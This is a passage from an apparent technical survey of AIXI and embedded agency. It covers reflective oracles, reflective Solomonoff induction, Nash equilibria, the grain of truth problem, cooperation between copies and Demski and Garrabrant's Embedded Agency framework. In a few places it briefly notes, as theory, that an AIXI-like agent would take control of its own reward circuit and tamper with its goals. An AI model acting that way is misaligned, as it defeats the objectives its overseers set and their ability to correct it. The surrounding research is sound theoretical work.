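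### Did the template help?

The template's main benefit was to separate problems that earlier critics had treated as one. Bensinger had listed an agent's takeover of its reward circuit as a sign of dualism, but in Soares's scheme it is a problem with the choice of score. The scheme also shows that ontology identification is a problem about goals, which a pure predictor doesn't have.

But the template also assumes that every agent faces the same environments, as in the Legg-Hutter measure, so that a higher score means a better agent. If the environments are the worlds that contain the agent, then two agents face different worlds. One program might score higher than another only because it happens to occur in worlds already full of diamond. Putting each program in turn into the same gap in one world would fix this, but someone would have to decide where the gap begins and ends, and that edge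 is another Cartesian boundary. So the form of the score may already favour the separation that Soares wanted to remove.

A reader of Demski and Garrabrant's post *Embedded World-Models* objected more broadly that theories of ideal rationality usually get their content by going a level above the agents they judge, which a guide for embedded agents can't do. A very good chess player might choose the same moves as someone who consulted all possible players and weighted their advice by past results, without following that rule even approximately. Another reader replied that this was like saying that people need aeroplanes and not fluid dynamics, and that general theories such as AIXI matter just as much as specialised ones.

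The reply defends Soares's project well, because designers use the score to judge an agent, and the agent never has to calculate it. Soares expected the answers to his questions to be uncomputable but still useful. The first reader's point is stronger against anyone who hopes that an embedded agent could also use the score to work out how to think.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) rejects the template's starting point. It builds its account from statements that are true or false, and treats goal-directed behaviour as something that happens in one part of the environment. On this view there is "little point" in separating agent from environment, so there is no need to search the world for a finished algorithm. But the account assumes that the whole system has a finite number of configurations, the kind of assumption about physics that Soares wanted to avoid.

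### Later answers

The question of what it means for a world to contain an agent has received the most attention. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines a class of environments whose rules can simulate any algorithm and in which any finite computation can take place within a limited region. It defines an embedded agent as an automaton, a simple abstract machine, that the environment simulates. This definition is exact and makes the agent part of its world from the start, but it covers only that class of environments, whereas Soares wanted a test for any possible reality.

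Kosoy and Appel made a more ambitious attempt in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which they present as a formal theory of naturalized induction. Their hypotheses cover both the state of the physical world and the results of computations, and each hypothesis can describe the physical world in its own terms. An operation they call the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. An agent can use this to locate itself in the world without a designer specifying where it is.

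An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probability distributions, so it need not assign a definite probability to everything. The theory needs these sets because, with a single distribution, the bridge transform implies that more or less every program is always running. This is the same difficulty raised by contrived codes that make any pattern look like any algorithm, and the theory has a definite way to deal with it.

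When Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, she called it her best guess about naturalized induction but reported little progress on its open problems. She thought the strongest objection was its "monotonicity principle", which means roughly that the agent can never prefer that fewer computations take place. Human preferences don't seem to work like that, since people would rather some things, such as suffering, didn't happen at all. Every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

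The other questions are further from being answered. Leike and Hutter's result showed that the problem of weights was harder than it had looked when Soares wrote, since there is no agreed choice of universal machine even for a dualist agent. In 2019 *Embedded Agency* still listed naturalized induction as an open problem, along with logical uncertainty and the "ontological crises" that occur when an agent's goals no longer fit its model of the world.

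## Can AIXI be changed so that its world contains agents like itself?

Soares had argued that a predictor with limited time gives zero probability to every world that could contain it. An unlimited predictor does the same, for a different reason. To solve this second problem, the MIRI researchers Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, kept most of Hutter's definition but gave the agent and its environment access to the same imaginary device, a reflective oracle. The resulting agent can consider worlds that contain other agents as powerful as itself.

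### Why Solomonoff induction can't predict itself

A Solomonoff predictor must identify which programs on its list will never print another bit, or it will get stuck running them. No program can do this in general, so the predictor needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always does it correctly. But a halting oracle works only for ordinary programs, not for machines that consult a halting oracle themselves. The predictor is such a machine, so its hypotheses include neither itself nor any world that contains it.

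Adding the predictor to the list by hand leads to a contradiction. Suppose a world works out which bit the predictor considers less likely and prints it. If the predictor leans towards 1, for example, the next bit is 0. Fallenstein and colleagues remark that someone could easily do this to a real predictor.

Two players who try to predict each other have the same problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can read the other's code. If the second predicts that the first will play heads, it plays tails. But if the first predicts that, it plays tails too. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both players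 predicting correctly. If each program runs the other to see what it does, neither finishes, because each simulation contains another simulation.

Game theory normally avoids this by letting players choose at random, but it also treats them as special, since the description of a game has to list them separately even though real players are physical objects like "rocks or clouds". This separation is much like AIXI's Cartesian boundary, and the paper on game theory was an attempt to remove it.

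### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult that same oracle. Each question names a machine *M*, an input *x* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 on that input with a probability of more than *p*. The machines can flip coins, and the oracle's own answers can be random. The oracle *O* has to meet two conditions:

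$$P(M^O(x) = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, x, p) = 1$$

$$P(M^O(x) = 0) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, x, p) = 0$$

Here $M^O$ is the machine *M* running with access to *O*. When neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probability.

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with a probability of 0.5, outputs 0 with a probability of 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for any *p* below 0.5 and 0 for any *p* above 0.8. For *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, either answer is allowed. If the machine always stops, either answer is allowed only when *p* equals the probability that the machine outputs 1.

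This small freedom is enough to avoid the paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *q*, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

- If *q* is less than one half, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time. The first condition then requires the oracle to answer 1 every time, so *q* would have to be 1.
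- If *q* is more than one half, the machine outputs 0 more than half the time. The second condition then requires the oracle to answer 0 every time, so *q* would have to be 0.
- If *q* is exactly one half, the machine outputs 1 half the time and neither condition applies.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin flip, and the machine outputs 1 with a probability of one half. If the machine queries the oracle about 0.3 instead, it outputs 1 with a probability of 0.3. In general, a machine that reverses the oracle's answer outputs 1 with a probability equal to the threshold in its query.

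The oracle's answers affect what the machines do, and the machines' behaviour limits its answers, so it isn't obvious that one oracle can meet the conditions for every machine at once. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some set of answers is consistent with the behaviour it produces, but their proof gives no way to find one. A year later, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) described a search that finds one. It fills in a table of rounded answers to the first *k* questions, runs the machines for *k* steps to check for violations, and then tries to extend the table to one more question with finer rounding. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. It returns to each value of *k* only a limited number of times, so the table eventually settles.

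This makes some reflective oracles limit-computable, which is how Hutter had at first described AIXI. It also follows that reflective oracles can't determine whether ordinary programs halt, because the random answers remove too much information. Fallenstein and colleagues had therefore replaced the predictor's halting oracle with one that provides less information but can handle questions about itself.

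### Reflective Solomonoff induction

In the reflective version of Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a machine that reads all the bits so far and outputs the next one. It can flip coins and consult the oracle. Some of these machines still run forever, so Fallenstein and colleagues replace each machine *M* with a completed one that always produces a bit:

1. Ask the oracle whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability of more than 0.5.
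2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, output the oracle's answer and stop.
3. On tails, ask again with 0.75 if the answer was 1, or with 0.25 if it was 0. Keep going in this way, halving the step each time.

Suppose *M* outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and never gets stuck. The oracle answers 1 for 0.5, 0 for 0.75, 1 for 0.625 and 1 for 0.6875. These answers are the first four binary digits of 0.7. The procedure stops at the four questions with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so the three answers of 1 contribute 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875 to the probability that it outputs 1. Later questions supply the rest of the 0.7.

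If a machine *M* sometimes gets stuck, its completed version gives each bit at least the probability that *M* gave it. The oracle's unconstrained answers determine how the remaining probability is split between 0 and 1. The procedure never runs *M*, so it can't get trapped in an endless chain of simulations.

To predict the next bit, the reflective predictor draws a completed machine at random according to the prior weights. It computes the probability that machine gives to the bits already seen, and keeps the machine with that probability. It repeats this until it keeps a machine, then uses that machine's next bit. This random sampling procedure carries out Bayesian updating. Suppose machines A and B have equal weight, and A gives the observed bits a probability of 0.5 while B gives them 0.25. Out of 400 draws, the predictor keeps about 100 As and 50 Bs, so A gets two thirds of the probability,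 as Bayes' rule requires.

A machine with access to the oracle can run all of these steps, so the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues state a theorem that the predictor learns the right probabilities in any environment such a machine can produce, though it may still guess individual bits wrong. This includes an environment that prints whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. There the predictor learns to give each bit a probability of one half, and since neither bit is then less likely, the environment's output is random too.

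So the repair restores realizability, though its details needed some work later. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that drawing and rejecting machines works only if a computer can calculate the prior weights to any desired precision. Common simplicity weights can often only be approximated from below, so the paper uses a different construction for them.

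### Why reflective AIXIs play a Nash equilibrium

Reflective AIXI is defined like AIXI, except that its environments are machines with access to the oracle. It also chooses its actions by asking the oracle. With two actions, L and R, and rewards scaled so that their expected values $V_L$ and $V_R$ lie between 0 and 1, the agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V_L - V_R + 1}{2}$$

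It then asks whether this probability is more than one half. In the earlier example, L was worth 0.4 and R was worth 0.2, so the probability is 0.6. The oracle must answer 1, and the agent takes L. If the two actions have equal value, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle can choose either, which does no harm. Leike and Hutter had found that such ties were part of why AIXI is so hard to compute. Reflective AIXI never needs to detect ties, because the oracle breaks them.

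If the second player in matching pennies shows heads with a probability above one half, the first player's oracle must answer heads. Tails is then the better choice for the second player, so its oracle must answer tails, which contradicts the assumption that it favors heads. The same reasoning rules out every possibility except both players choosing at random with equal odds. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

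Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that, in games where each player moves once, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets its two conditions for the questions they ask. The randomness that game theory had assumed therefore comes from the oracle's answers, and the players are ordinary parts of the program that describes the world. For reflective AIXI, the 2015 slides say only that it "roughly" plays a Nash equilibrium, once it has learned that its world contains others like it.

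Many games have several equilibria, and which one the agents play depends on the oracle. Two cars that meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and there is a consistent oracle for each convention. Two reflective AIXIs would follow the same convention, but only because the definition gives them the same oracle.

In their slides on this work, the critics presented AIXI and Solomonoff induction as the closest thing to a definition of learning optimally in the real world. They called the inability to model equally powerful systems "a pretty fundamental flaw" and concluded that the two definitions were "not exactly right, but a large step forward". That is far milder than Bensinger's claim that Solomonoff induction can't be a foundation for AI. The mathematics supports the milder view, because the repair kept the weights, the updating and the choice of the action with the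 highest expected reward. Fallenstein and colleagues also had another reason to study agents this powerful. Real agents are limited and are part of their environment, so a model of agents that are part of their environment but not limited could show which difficulties come from each property.

### The grain of truth problem

The same oracle solved a problem that game theorists had been working on since 1993. That year, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts rationally on their beliefs and gives some probability, however small, to what the others really do. This probability is called the "grain of truth". The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face.

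If an agent considers only a small class of strategies for the other player, its own best response can belong to that class. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the only strategies are to cooperate until some chosen round and then defect forever, defecting earlier if the other player does. A rational player who believes this will also cooperate for a while and then defect forever, so the best response is in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, Leike and colleagues report that the best response falls outside it. They describe this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers, as AIXI is.

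Their solution is the class of all strategies that a machine with a reflective oracle can carry out. It includes every computable strategy. It also includes the weighted mixture of all its members and the best response to that mixture.

Several earlier theorems had seemed to rule out a result like this. John Nachbar had proved, for example, that no class of strategies can have four particular properties at once. One is that every randomized strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart there, which only picks actions that the randomized strategy takes with at least some minimum probability. The reflective class lacks this property. It contains a strategy that, in round *t*, uses the oracle to find out what the *t*-th machine on a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so each one eventually takes an action that this strategy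 never would.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young made a different argument, based on adding a tiny random amount to each payoff. Players are then almost never exactly indifferent between two actions, so rational players stop choosing at random. In matching pennies, an opponent who learned to predict such a player would win every round. Leike and colleagues' class is countable, so it can't include every real-valued change to the payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the outputs the oracle assigns to machines that run forever can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answer is mathematically sound, but it makes the players' randomness depend partly on how a hypothetical oracle assigns outputs to machines that never produce any.

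The 2025 paper also corrects the 2016 one, which Wyeth and colleagues say concentrated on games the players don't know, and so did not fully formulate or prove a solution to the problem Kalai and Lehrer had posed. They supply the proof for known repeated games and show that the players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Taylor, one of the MIRI researchers who had modified it, worked together on the 2025 paper, along with Leike and others.

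### When the players don't know the game

The oracle doesn't solve the problem of weights. Leike and colleagues give an example of two reflective agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that they have an opponent. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by predicting the other and changing its own play, but each starts with a dogmatic prior that favours its own routine, so neither tries. They never approach an equilibrium, even though both have a grain of truth.

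Leike and colleagues therefore turned to Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were real, and then draws again. This makes it try things that a purely Bayesian agent would avoid as too risky. They proved that if all the agents do this, the probability that each one's strategy is almost the best possible response to the others' approaches one. This holds in any computable game, even if the agents don't know the rules at the start. The strategies are also limit-computable.

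The guarantee has two limits. The agents may still respond badly in situations that never come up, because they have no chance to learn about them. The guarantee also compares an agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that has made an irreversible mistake, such as walking off a cliff, still meets the standard if no other action would now do better. Thompson sampling makes such mistakes more likely, because the extra exploration that the theorem relies on includes actions that can't be undone.

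### Agents that predict themselves

The 2015 version of AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it doesn't predict its own actions. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI, which plans one step at a time, does predict them, because it applies reflective Solomonoff induction to the joint history of actions and percepts. Joint AIXI, which also predicts both but has no oracle, could behave in ways that fall outside its own hypotheses. The oracle allows a machine in the agent's hypothesis class to produce its choices, so the usual convergence results apply as long as the environment is in the class too.

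Wyeth also found that the oracle makes the choice between a dualist and an embedded starting point much less important. He compared two sets of beliefs. One is a single mixture ξ over joint histories. The other keeps a mixture ψ over environments separate from a mixture ζ over the agent's own policies, as an earlier agent called Self-AIXI does. He showed that for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$,

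$$c_1 \, \psi\zeta \;\le\; \xi \;\le\; c_2 \, \psi\zeta$$

A machine with the oracle can calculate either set of beliefs, so each is a hypothesis within the other, with a fixed prior weight. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. This is probably the most surprising result in this line of work, since MIRI had treated the separation of agent and environment as a basic fault. Wyeth and Hutter had proved that, without the oracle, this kind of lower bound on prior weight fails for joint AIXI.

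Wyeth's theorem about agents that trust themselves was supposed to hold, for small enough δ, for any agent that gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the true environment combined with its own way of choosing. In May 2026, his post still marked the theorem as broken. He thinks it is probably false as stated, though a special "cooperative" oracle might save it.

The sink-or-swim puzzle shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will keep choosing as it does now, which means staying on its island. The other 1% goes to hypotheses in which it jumps into the water and sinks. To evaluate jumping, the agent has to suppose that it jumps, which rules out the 99% and leaves only hypotheses in which it sinks. So it stays on the island, as it expected to. Making the 1% smaller doesn't help, because supposing the jump still rules out everything else.

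A similar question arises if the agent reads its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its next action, and would then have to evaluate each alternative by supposing that it takes an action it considers nearly impossible. The calculation is still defined because the probabilities never reach zero, but Wyeth leaves open what the agent would do.

### Cooperating with a copy

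Self-prediction matters most when an agent meets its own copy. Suppose two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma once. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Reflective AIXI treats its copy's choice as independent of its own. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, which is always more, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

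Now suppose the agent treats its own choice as evidence of its twin's, and believes that the twin will make the same choice with probability *s*. Cooperating is worth 3*s*, and defecting is worth *s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 − 4*s*. The agent cooperates if *s* is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

Wyeth had mentioned games between copies as a question he had not yet studied, and Meulemans and colleagues took it up in November 2025. Their agents have beliefs about entire universes, which include the agent as well as everything around it. Reflective oracles allow the real universe to be among these hypotheses even when it contains other agents of the same kind.

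The correlation between twins follows from the preference for short programs, so it doesn't have to be built in. Suppose a program for an agent takes 1,000 bits. A universe with two unrelated agents needs about 2,000 bits to describe them, while one with two copies of the same agent needs 1,000 and a short instruction to use the program twice. The prior therefore gives far more weight to the universe with copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

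When the real universe is among their hypotheses, these agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's strategy is then almost the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium in one respect, since an agent's beliefs about choices it never makes may be wrong. It also relies on evidential decision theory, and anyone who rejects the reasoning of the agent that won't stroke a kitten may not accept these agents' reasons for cooperating. Still, these agents can draw conclusions about one another from knowing that they are alike, which the critics wanted and AIXI can't do.

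Wyeth's constants are consistent with this. With enough evidence, an agent can learn the same things under either way of setting up its beliefs, but its starting weights can determine what it does the first time it meets its twin.

### What the oracle leaves out

Demski and Garrabrant later complained that AIXI is made of more powerful stuff than its environment. Reflective oracles remove this difference by making the environment more powerful. In Fallenstein and colleagues' model, even the laws of physics can use the oracle, but a real agent has to fit into a world that doesn't have one.

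The slides include this caveat: "But the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles!" Real systems will have to predict one another under logical uncertainty. Leike and colleagues hoped that approximating the oracle might lead to practical methods. But their search is infeasible as it stands, because the first ten questions alone have about $10^{30}$ possible tables of rounded answers.

Wyeth and colleagues also say they can't easily justify the assumption that separate agents share an oracle, although the convergence theorems for several players depend on it. They find the assumption more reasonable for one agent that predicts itself, and suggest it might also suit members of a common culture. Wyeth considers the oracle a fair model for agents of similar intelligence that reason about each other. That leaves out the case Yudkowsky had raised, in which an AI has to judge a successor smarter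 than itself.

Reflective AIXI also leaves out the agent's body. A world in its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of the agent, running on a chip under a loose anvil, and the agent can predict what the anvil will do to the copy. But it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside that world, and it plans as if it will control all of its later choices. Like AIXItl, it would lose Soares's Precommitment game because it can't write to the registers that Omega inspects, and an oracle doesn't change that. It may be worse than AIXI at predicting its own death, because the oracle supplies outputs for machines that would otherwise run forever without producing any. This removes the missing probability that Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpreted as the chance of dying.

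Self-reflective AIXI does better here, because it can learn that radiation or heat sometimes changes what it does. But none of its hypotheses include damage to the oracle it uses to choose actions, so even this agent can't predict that an anvil would destroy that part of it.

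## What part does AIXI play in "Embedded Agency"?

Reflective oracles removed one difference between AIXI and its world by making the world as powerful as the agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant returned to Hutter's original definition of AIXI and used it to explain all the differences together. *Embedded Agency* appeared as a series of illustrated posts in autumn 2018 and as an article in 2019. It surveys open problems and proves very little.

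### Alexei and Emmy

The article begins with two cartoon characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of images. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every game it might be in his head, and he knows exactly what each sequence of presses would produce in each one. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change how he thinks.

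Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and her choice is one more fact about it. She has no function that takes her actions as input and returns their outcomes. Since she will make only one choice, it isn't clear what it means for that choice to be better than the others. The world is too big for her to model in full detail. She can improve herself, but she might damage her own goals in the process. She is also made of ordinary parts, and some of them might start working against her.

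AIXI comes in as the theory of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant print Hutter's equation, call agents of this kind "dualistic", and describe embedded agents by four properties. Each property reverses something about AIXI, and each suggests a research problem:

| AIXI | An embedded agent | Research problem |
|---|---|---|
| Acts and observes through fixed channels | Has no well-defined channels | Decision theory: how to choose when the outcome is not a function of the action |
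| Is larger than its environment | Is smaller than its environment | Embedded world-models: how to model a world that doesn't fit in the agent's head |
| Does not reason about itself | Can reason about itself and improve itself | Robust delegation: how to build a more capable successor that still serves the original goals |
| Consists of more powerful stuff than its environment | Consists of similar parts to its environment | Subsystem alignment: how to stop the parts from working against the whole |

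Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four properties overlap. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, which would make it unclear which channels belong to the agent.

AIXI is more useful for some of these problems than for others. Decision theory corresponds to the maxima in Hutter's equation, world-models to the sum over programs, and delegation, loosely, to the bracketed rewards. Since AIXI would try to take control of its rewards, Demski and Garrabrant prefer Dewey's design, in which the agent uses its current goals to judge the predicted results of each plan. A plan to tamper with those goals then scores poorly, though someone still has to specify them.

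AIXI has no parts, so nothing in its equation corresponds to subsystem alignment. "Embedded Agency" doesn't mention AIXI when it discusses that problem. Its main example is evolution, a search for organisms that reproduce well, which produced humans who want many other things.

### What "arg max" takes for granted

The simplest dualist model in the article is "arg max" alone, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the best action. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show what happens without such a function. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the rules of its world. It looks for a proof that if it takes the $5 it gets *x*, and if it takes the $10 it gets *y*. If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

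If the agent could prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, it would take the $5. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" would be true because the agent doesn't take the $10. This reasoning is circular, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

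Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take the 10 has to divide zero by zero to work out what it would get by taking it. Giving the agent a little doubt makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still be silly. If the agent would take the 10 only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will associate taking the 10 with being broken.

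AIXI doesn't have this problem, because every environment on its list accepts either action as input and returns a result for each. Hutter's theory thus relies on the Cartesian boundary to define what each action would lead to, and anyone who removes the boundary has to find another way to define it.

### "A bit of a foil"

Demski and Garrabrant write that they set up AIXI as "a bit of a foil", but it can also be an inspiration. AIXI makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy the same way.

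"Embedded Agency" can draw on a definition of Alexei exact enough for anyone to work out what he would do in a small case and to prove things about him in general, though it can't be claiming that anyone knows how to build him. Nobody has a comparable definition for Emmy, not even for the choice between $5 and $10. AIXI therefore serves as a standard for what a finished theory should look like, much as the Legg-Hutter measure had for Soares and Fallenstein.

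They understand Alexei less well than this suggests, though, because AIXI's procedure is clear but how well it works is much less clear. Leike and Hutter had already shown that an unlucky choice of universal machine can make AIXI do nothing useful. *Embedded Agency* asks whether AIXI performs well when the true world is not among the hypotheses it considers, and answers "We don't know."

### Twenty bits

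The article's most detailed concession is about prediction. Although AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, Demski and Garrabrant say that it "assumes all possible algorithms are computable, not that the world is".

Their argument treats each hypothesis as an expert who gives a probability to every possible next observation. The prior weight of a hypothesis is the agent's initial trust in that expert. A predictor loses one bit if it gave the correct observation a probability of 1/2, and two bits if it gave it 1/4. Its total loss over a sequence *x* is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to *x*.

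Let $h$ be one of the experts, $w(h)$ its prior weight, and $\xi$ the weighted mixture of all of them. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms is $w(h)\,h(x)$. Therefore

$$\xi(x) \ge w(h)\,h(x)$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w(h)}$$

A program of 20 bits has a weight of $2^{-20}$, so the last term is 20. The mixture's loss exceeds that program's by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it.

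Suppose a source that no computer could imitate produces 10,000 bits, and a 20-bit program gives each correct bit a probability of 0.9. The program loses about 0.152 bits on each one, or about 1,520 in total. The mixture loses at most about 1,540, while always assigning a probability of 0.5 would lose 10,000.

Bayes' rule also shows what the mixture gets for its losses. Its excess loss at any moment is exactly

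$$\log_2 \frac{\text{present weight of } h}{\text{prior weight of } h}$$

If the program's weight has risen from $2^{-20}$ to 1/4, the mixture has lost 18 bits more than the program. The difference can't exceed 20 bits because a weight can't exceed 1, and at a weight of 1 the mixture makes the same predictions as the program.

A reader of *Embedded World-Models*, the post in the series that contained this argument, asked how AIXI could be defined if the actual world had no weight. It can be, because the definition uses only the agent's list of programs and the history so far, and every finite history has a program that prints it.

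In his chapter *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg separates the two guarantees. A predictor is universally reliable if it learns to predict every computable source, which helps only if the world is computable. It is universally optimal if it does about as well as any computable predictor on every sequence. Optimality is easier to defend, because the limits of computation certainly apply to people who design predictors, whether or not they apply to nature.

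But Sterkenburg also points out a difficulty that goes back to a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam. If only computable predictors are possible, the mixture is impossible. No computable predictor could have the same guarantee, because some program always prints the bit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor loses at least one bit on every prediction, while the program loses nothing. So a predictor that matches all the computable ones must itself be uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant similarly complain that AIXI defines rationality using an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about.

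### What the bound leaves out

A predictor can have a small excess loss and still have bad beliefs. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that heads has a probability of 1/3 or of 2/3, and starts by giving them equal probability. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. When heads is ten ahead, the odds are 1,024 to 1. But because the coin is fair, tails will be ten ahead at some later time, and the learner will be just as confident of 1/3, and it will keep swinging between the two hypotheses forever.

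The learner stays within the bound because its loss never exceeds that of the better of its two hypotheses by more than one bit. But while it puts nearly all its weight on the 2/3 hypothesis, it gives heads a probability of about 67%, even though the coin lands heads only half the time. AIXI's hypotheses include a fair coin, so only an uncomputable source could cause this kind of error in AIXI.

Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong without realizability. A learner's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, its probabilities can fail to match frequencies, and its estimates of averages or hidden quantities can be badly wrong. It may also get causes wrong. For example, it might predict storms very well from a falling barometer without having learned whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm.

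Errors about causes matter most to an agent that acts, and the bound says nothing about how much reward such an agent will earn. Demski and Garrabrant mention two results about reward, and both assume realizability:

- If nature really picks the environment at random according to AIXI's prior, then AIXI gets the highest expected reward. They call this fairly trivial, because AIXI's definition says almost the same thing.
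- An agent that uses Thompson sampling eventually does nearly as well as possible in any environment that a computer with random numbers could produce. The proof needs the true environment to keep enough weight for the agent to go on drawing it. If the true environment isn't on the list, the agent may only ever follow plans made for other worlds.

However, realizability isn't enough. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. An agent that always takes the same road to work can miss a better one forever without making a bad prediction, and the same problem arises with the dogmatic prior. Laurent Orseau had proved that AIXI does not always come to act optimally even when the environment is computable. So Demski and Garrabrant are, if anything, generous to AIXI when they present realizability as the missing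 assumption.

### The theorist and the programmer

To explain their objection, Demski and Garrabrant imagine a dispute between a computer science theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody could ever run the theorist's model because it needs too much computing power. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also matters for programs people can run.

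"Embedded Agency" sides with the theorist, as one would expect from MIRI's use of unbounded analysis. The blog version of *Embedded World-Models* says, "The answers to the puzzles I'm pointing at don't need to run." "Embedded Agency" objects to AIXI because the feature that makes it impossible to run also makes it too different from an embedded agent. AIXI updates exactly, over a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, so it can shed light on whatever part of a real agent does roughly the same. But an embedded agent also has to solve problems that are "different in kind".

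If a computer were big enough to run AIXItl, the programmer would have no objection left, but AIXItl would still be too small to simulate a world containing that computer. The objection about size therefore doesn't depend on uncomputability.

The phrase "different in kind" needs more support than the introduction gives it. There, Emmy can't store even one correct hypothesis about her world. Later, Demski and Garrabrant admit that she might know the laws of physics and the starting conditions, and face only logical uncertainty about what follows from them. This is a better argument for a difference in kind. Bayes' rule raises or lowers a hypothesis according to the probability it gave to what happened. If Emmy can't work out that probability, she doesn't know how to update, and more observations won't help. (Garrabrant and four colleagues had proposed a way to handle this, called logical induction,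 in 2016.)

An agent can also have some of the four properties without the others. Reflective AIXI's inventors designed it to live among its equals, but a reader noticed that Demski and Garrabrant exclude it by calling embedded agents non-Bayesian and limited in resources. The reader suggested that "a theory for embedded agents" could mean a theory about agents in a world with others as powerful as themselves, or a theory that also applies to very weak agents. Reflective AIXI belongs to the first kind of theory. It can't explain why one real robot has a better design than another.

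Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance even about approximate Bayesian updating. Any predictor we can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limits, and every such approximation loses the universal guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He thinks the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build something like AIXI, but less of a problem for Demski and Garrabrant, who need AIXI only as a clear statement of what a dualist agent assumes.

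### Windows inside Linux

A reader of the post on decision theory thought the whole problem was an illusion. A drawing program works the same in a Windows virtual machine on a Linux computer as it does on a computer with only Windows. The reader asked why a computation's inputs and outputs should change when it runs inside another computation. A processor has a definite number of pins, and a person has a definite number of motor neurons. Engineers also use the ideal gas law, although no real gas obeys it.

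Another reader answered that physics has no labels for inputs and outputs. The pins are an arrangement of matter, and other matter can heat them, break them or carry information away from them.

The comparison does show that one of the four properties is too strong. A virtual machine is a Cartesian boundary built by engineers, and it usually holds. An embedded agent can therefore have channels that are well defined for ordinary purposes, although something else could still cross the boundary.

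But the drawing program never has to predict Linux. A program inside Windows that tried to simulate the entire computer would face the same problem as Soares's bounded predictor. Linux can also pause Windows, alter its memory, or start a second copy from the same saved state. If both copies get the same input, they will give the same output. The reader thought neither copy should choose as if it were deciding for both, because each controls only its own output. Many decision theorists would agree, but counting pins doesn't settle the question.

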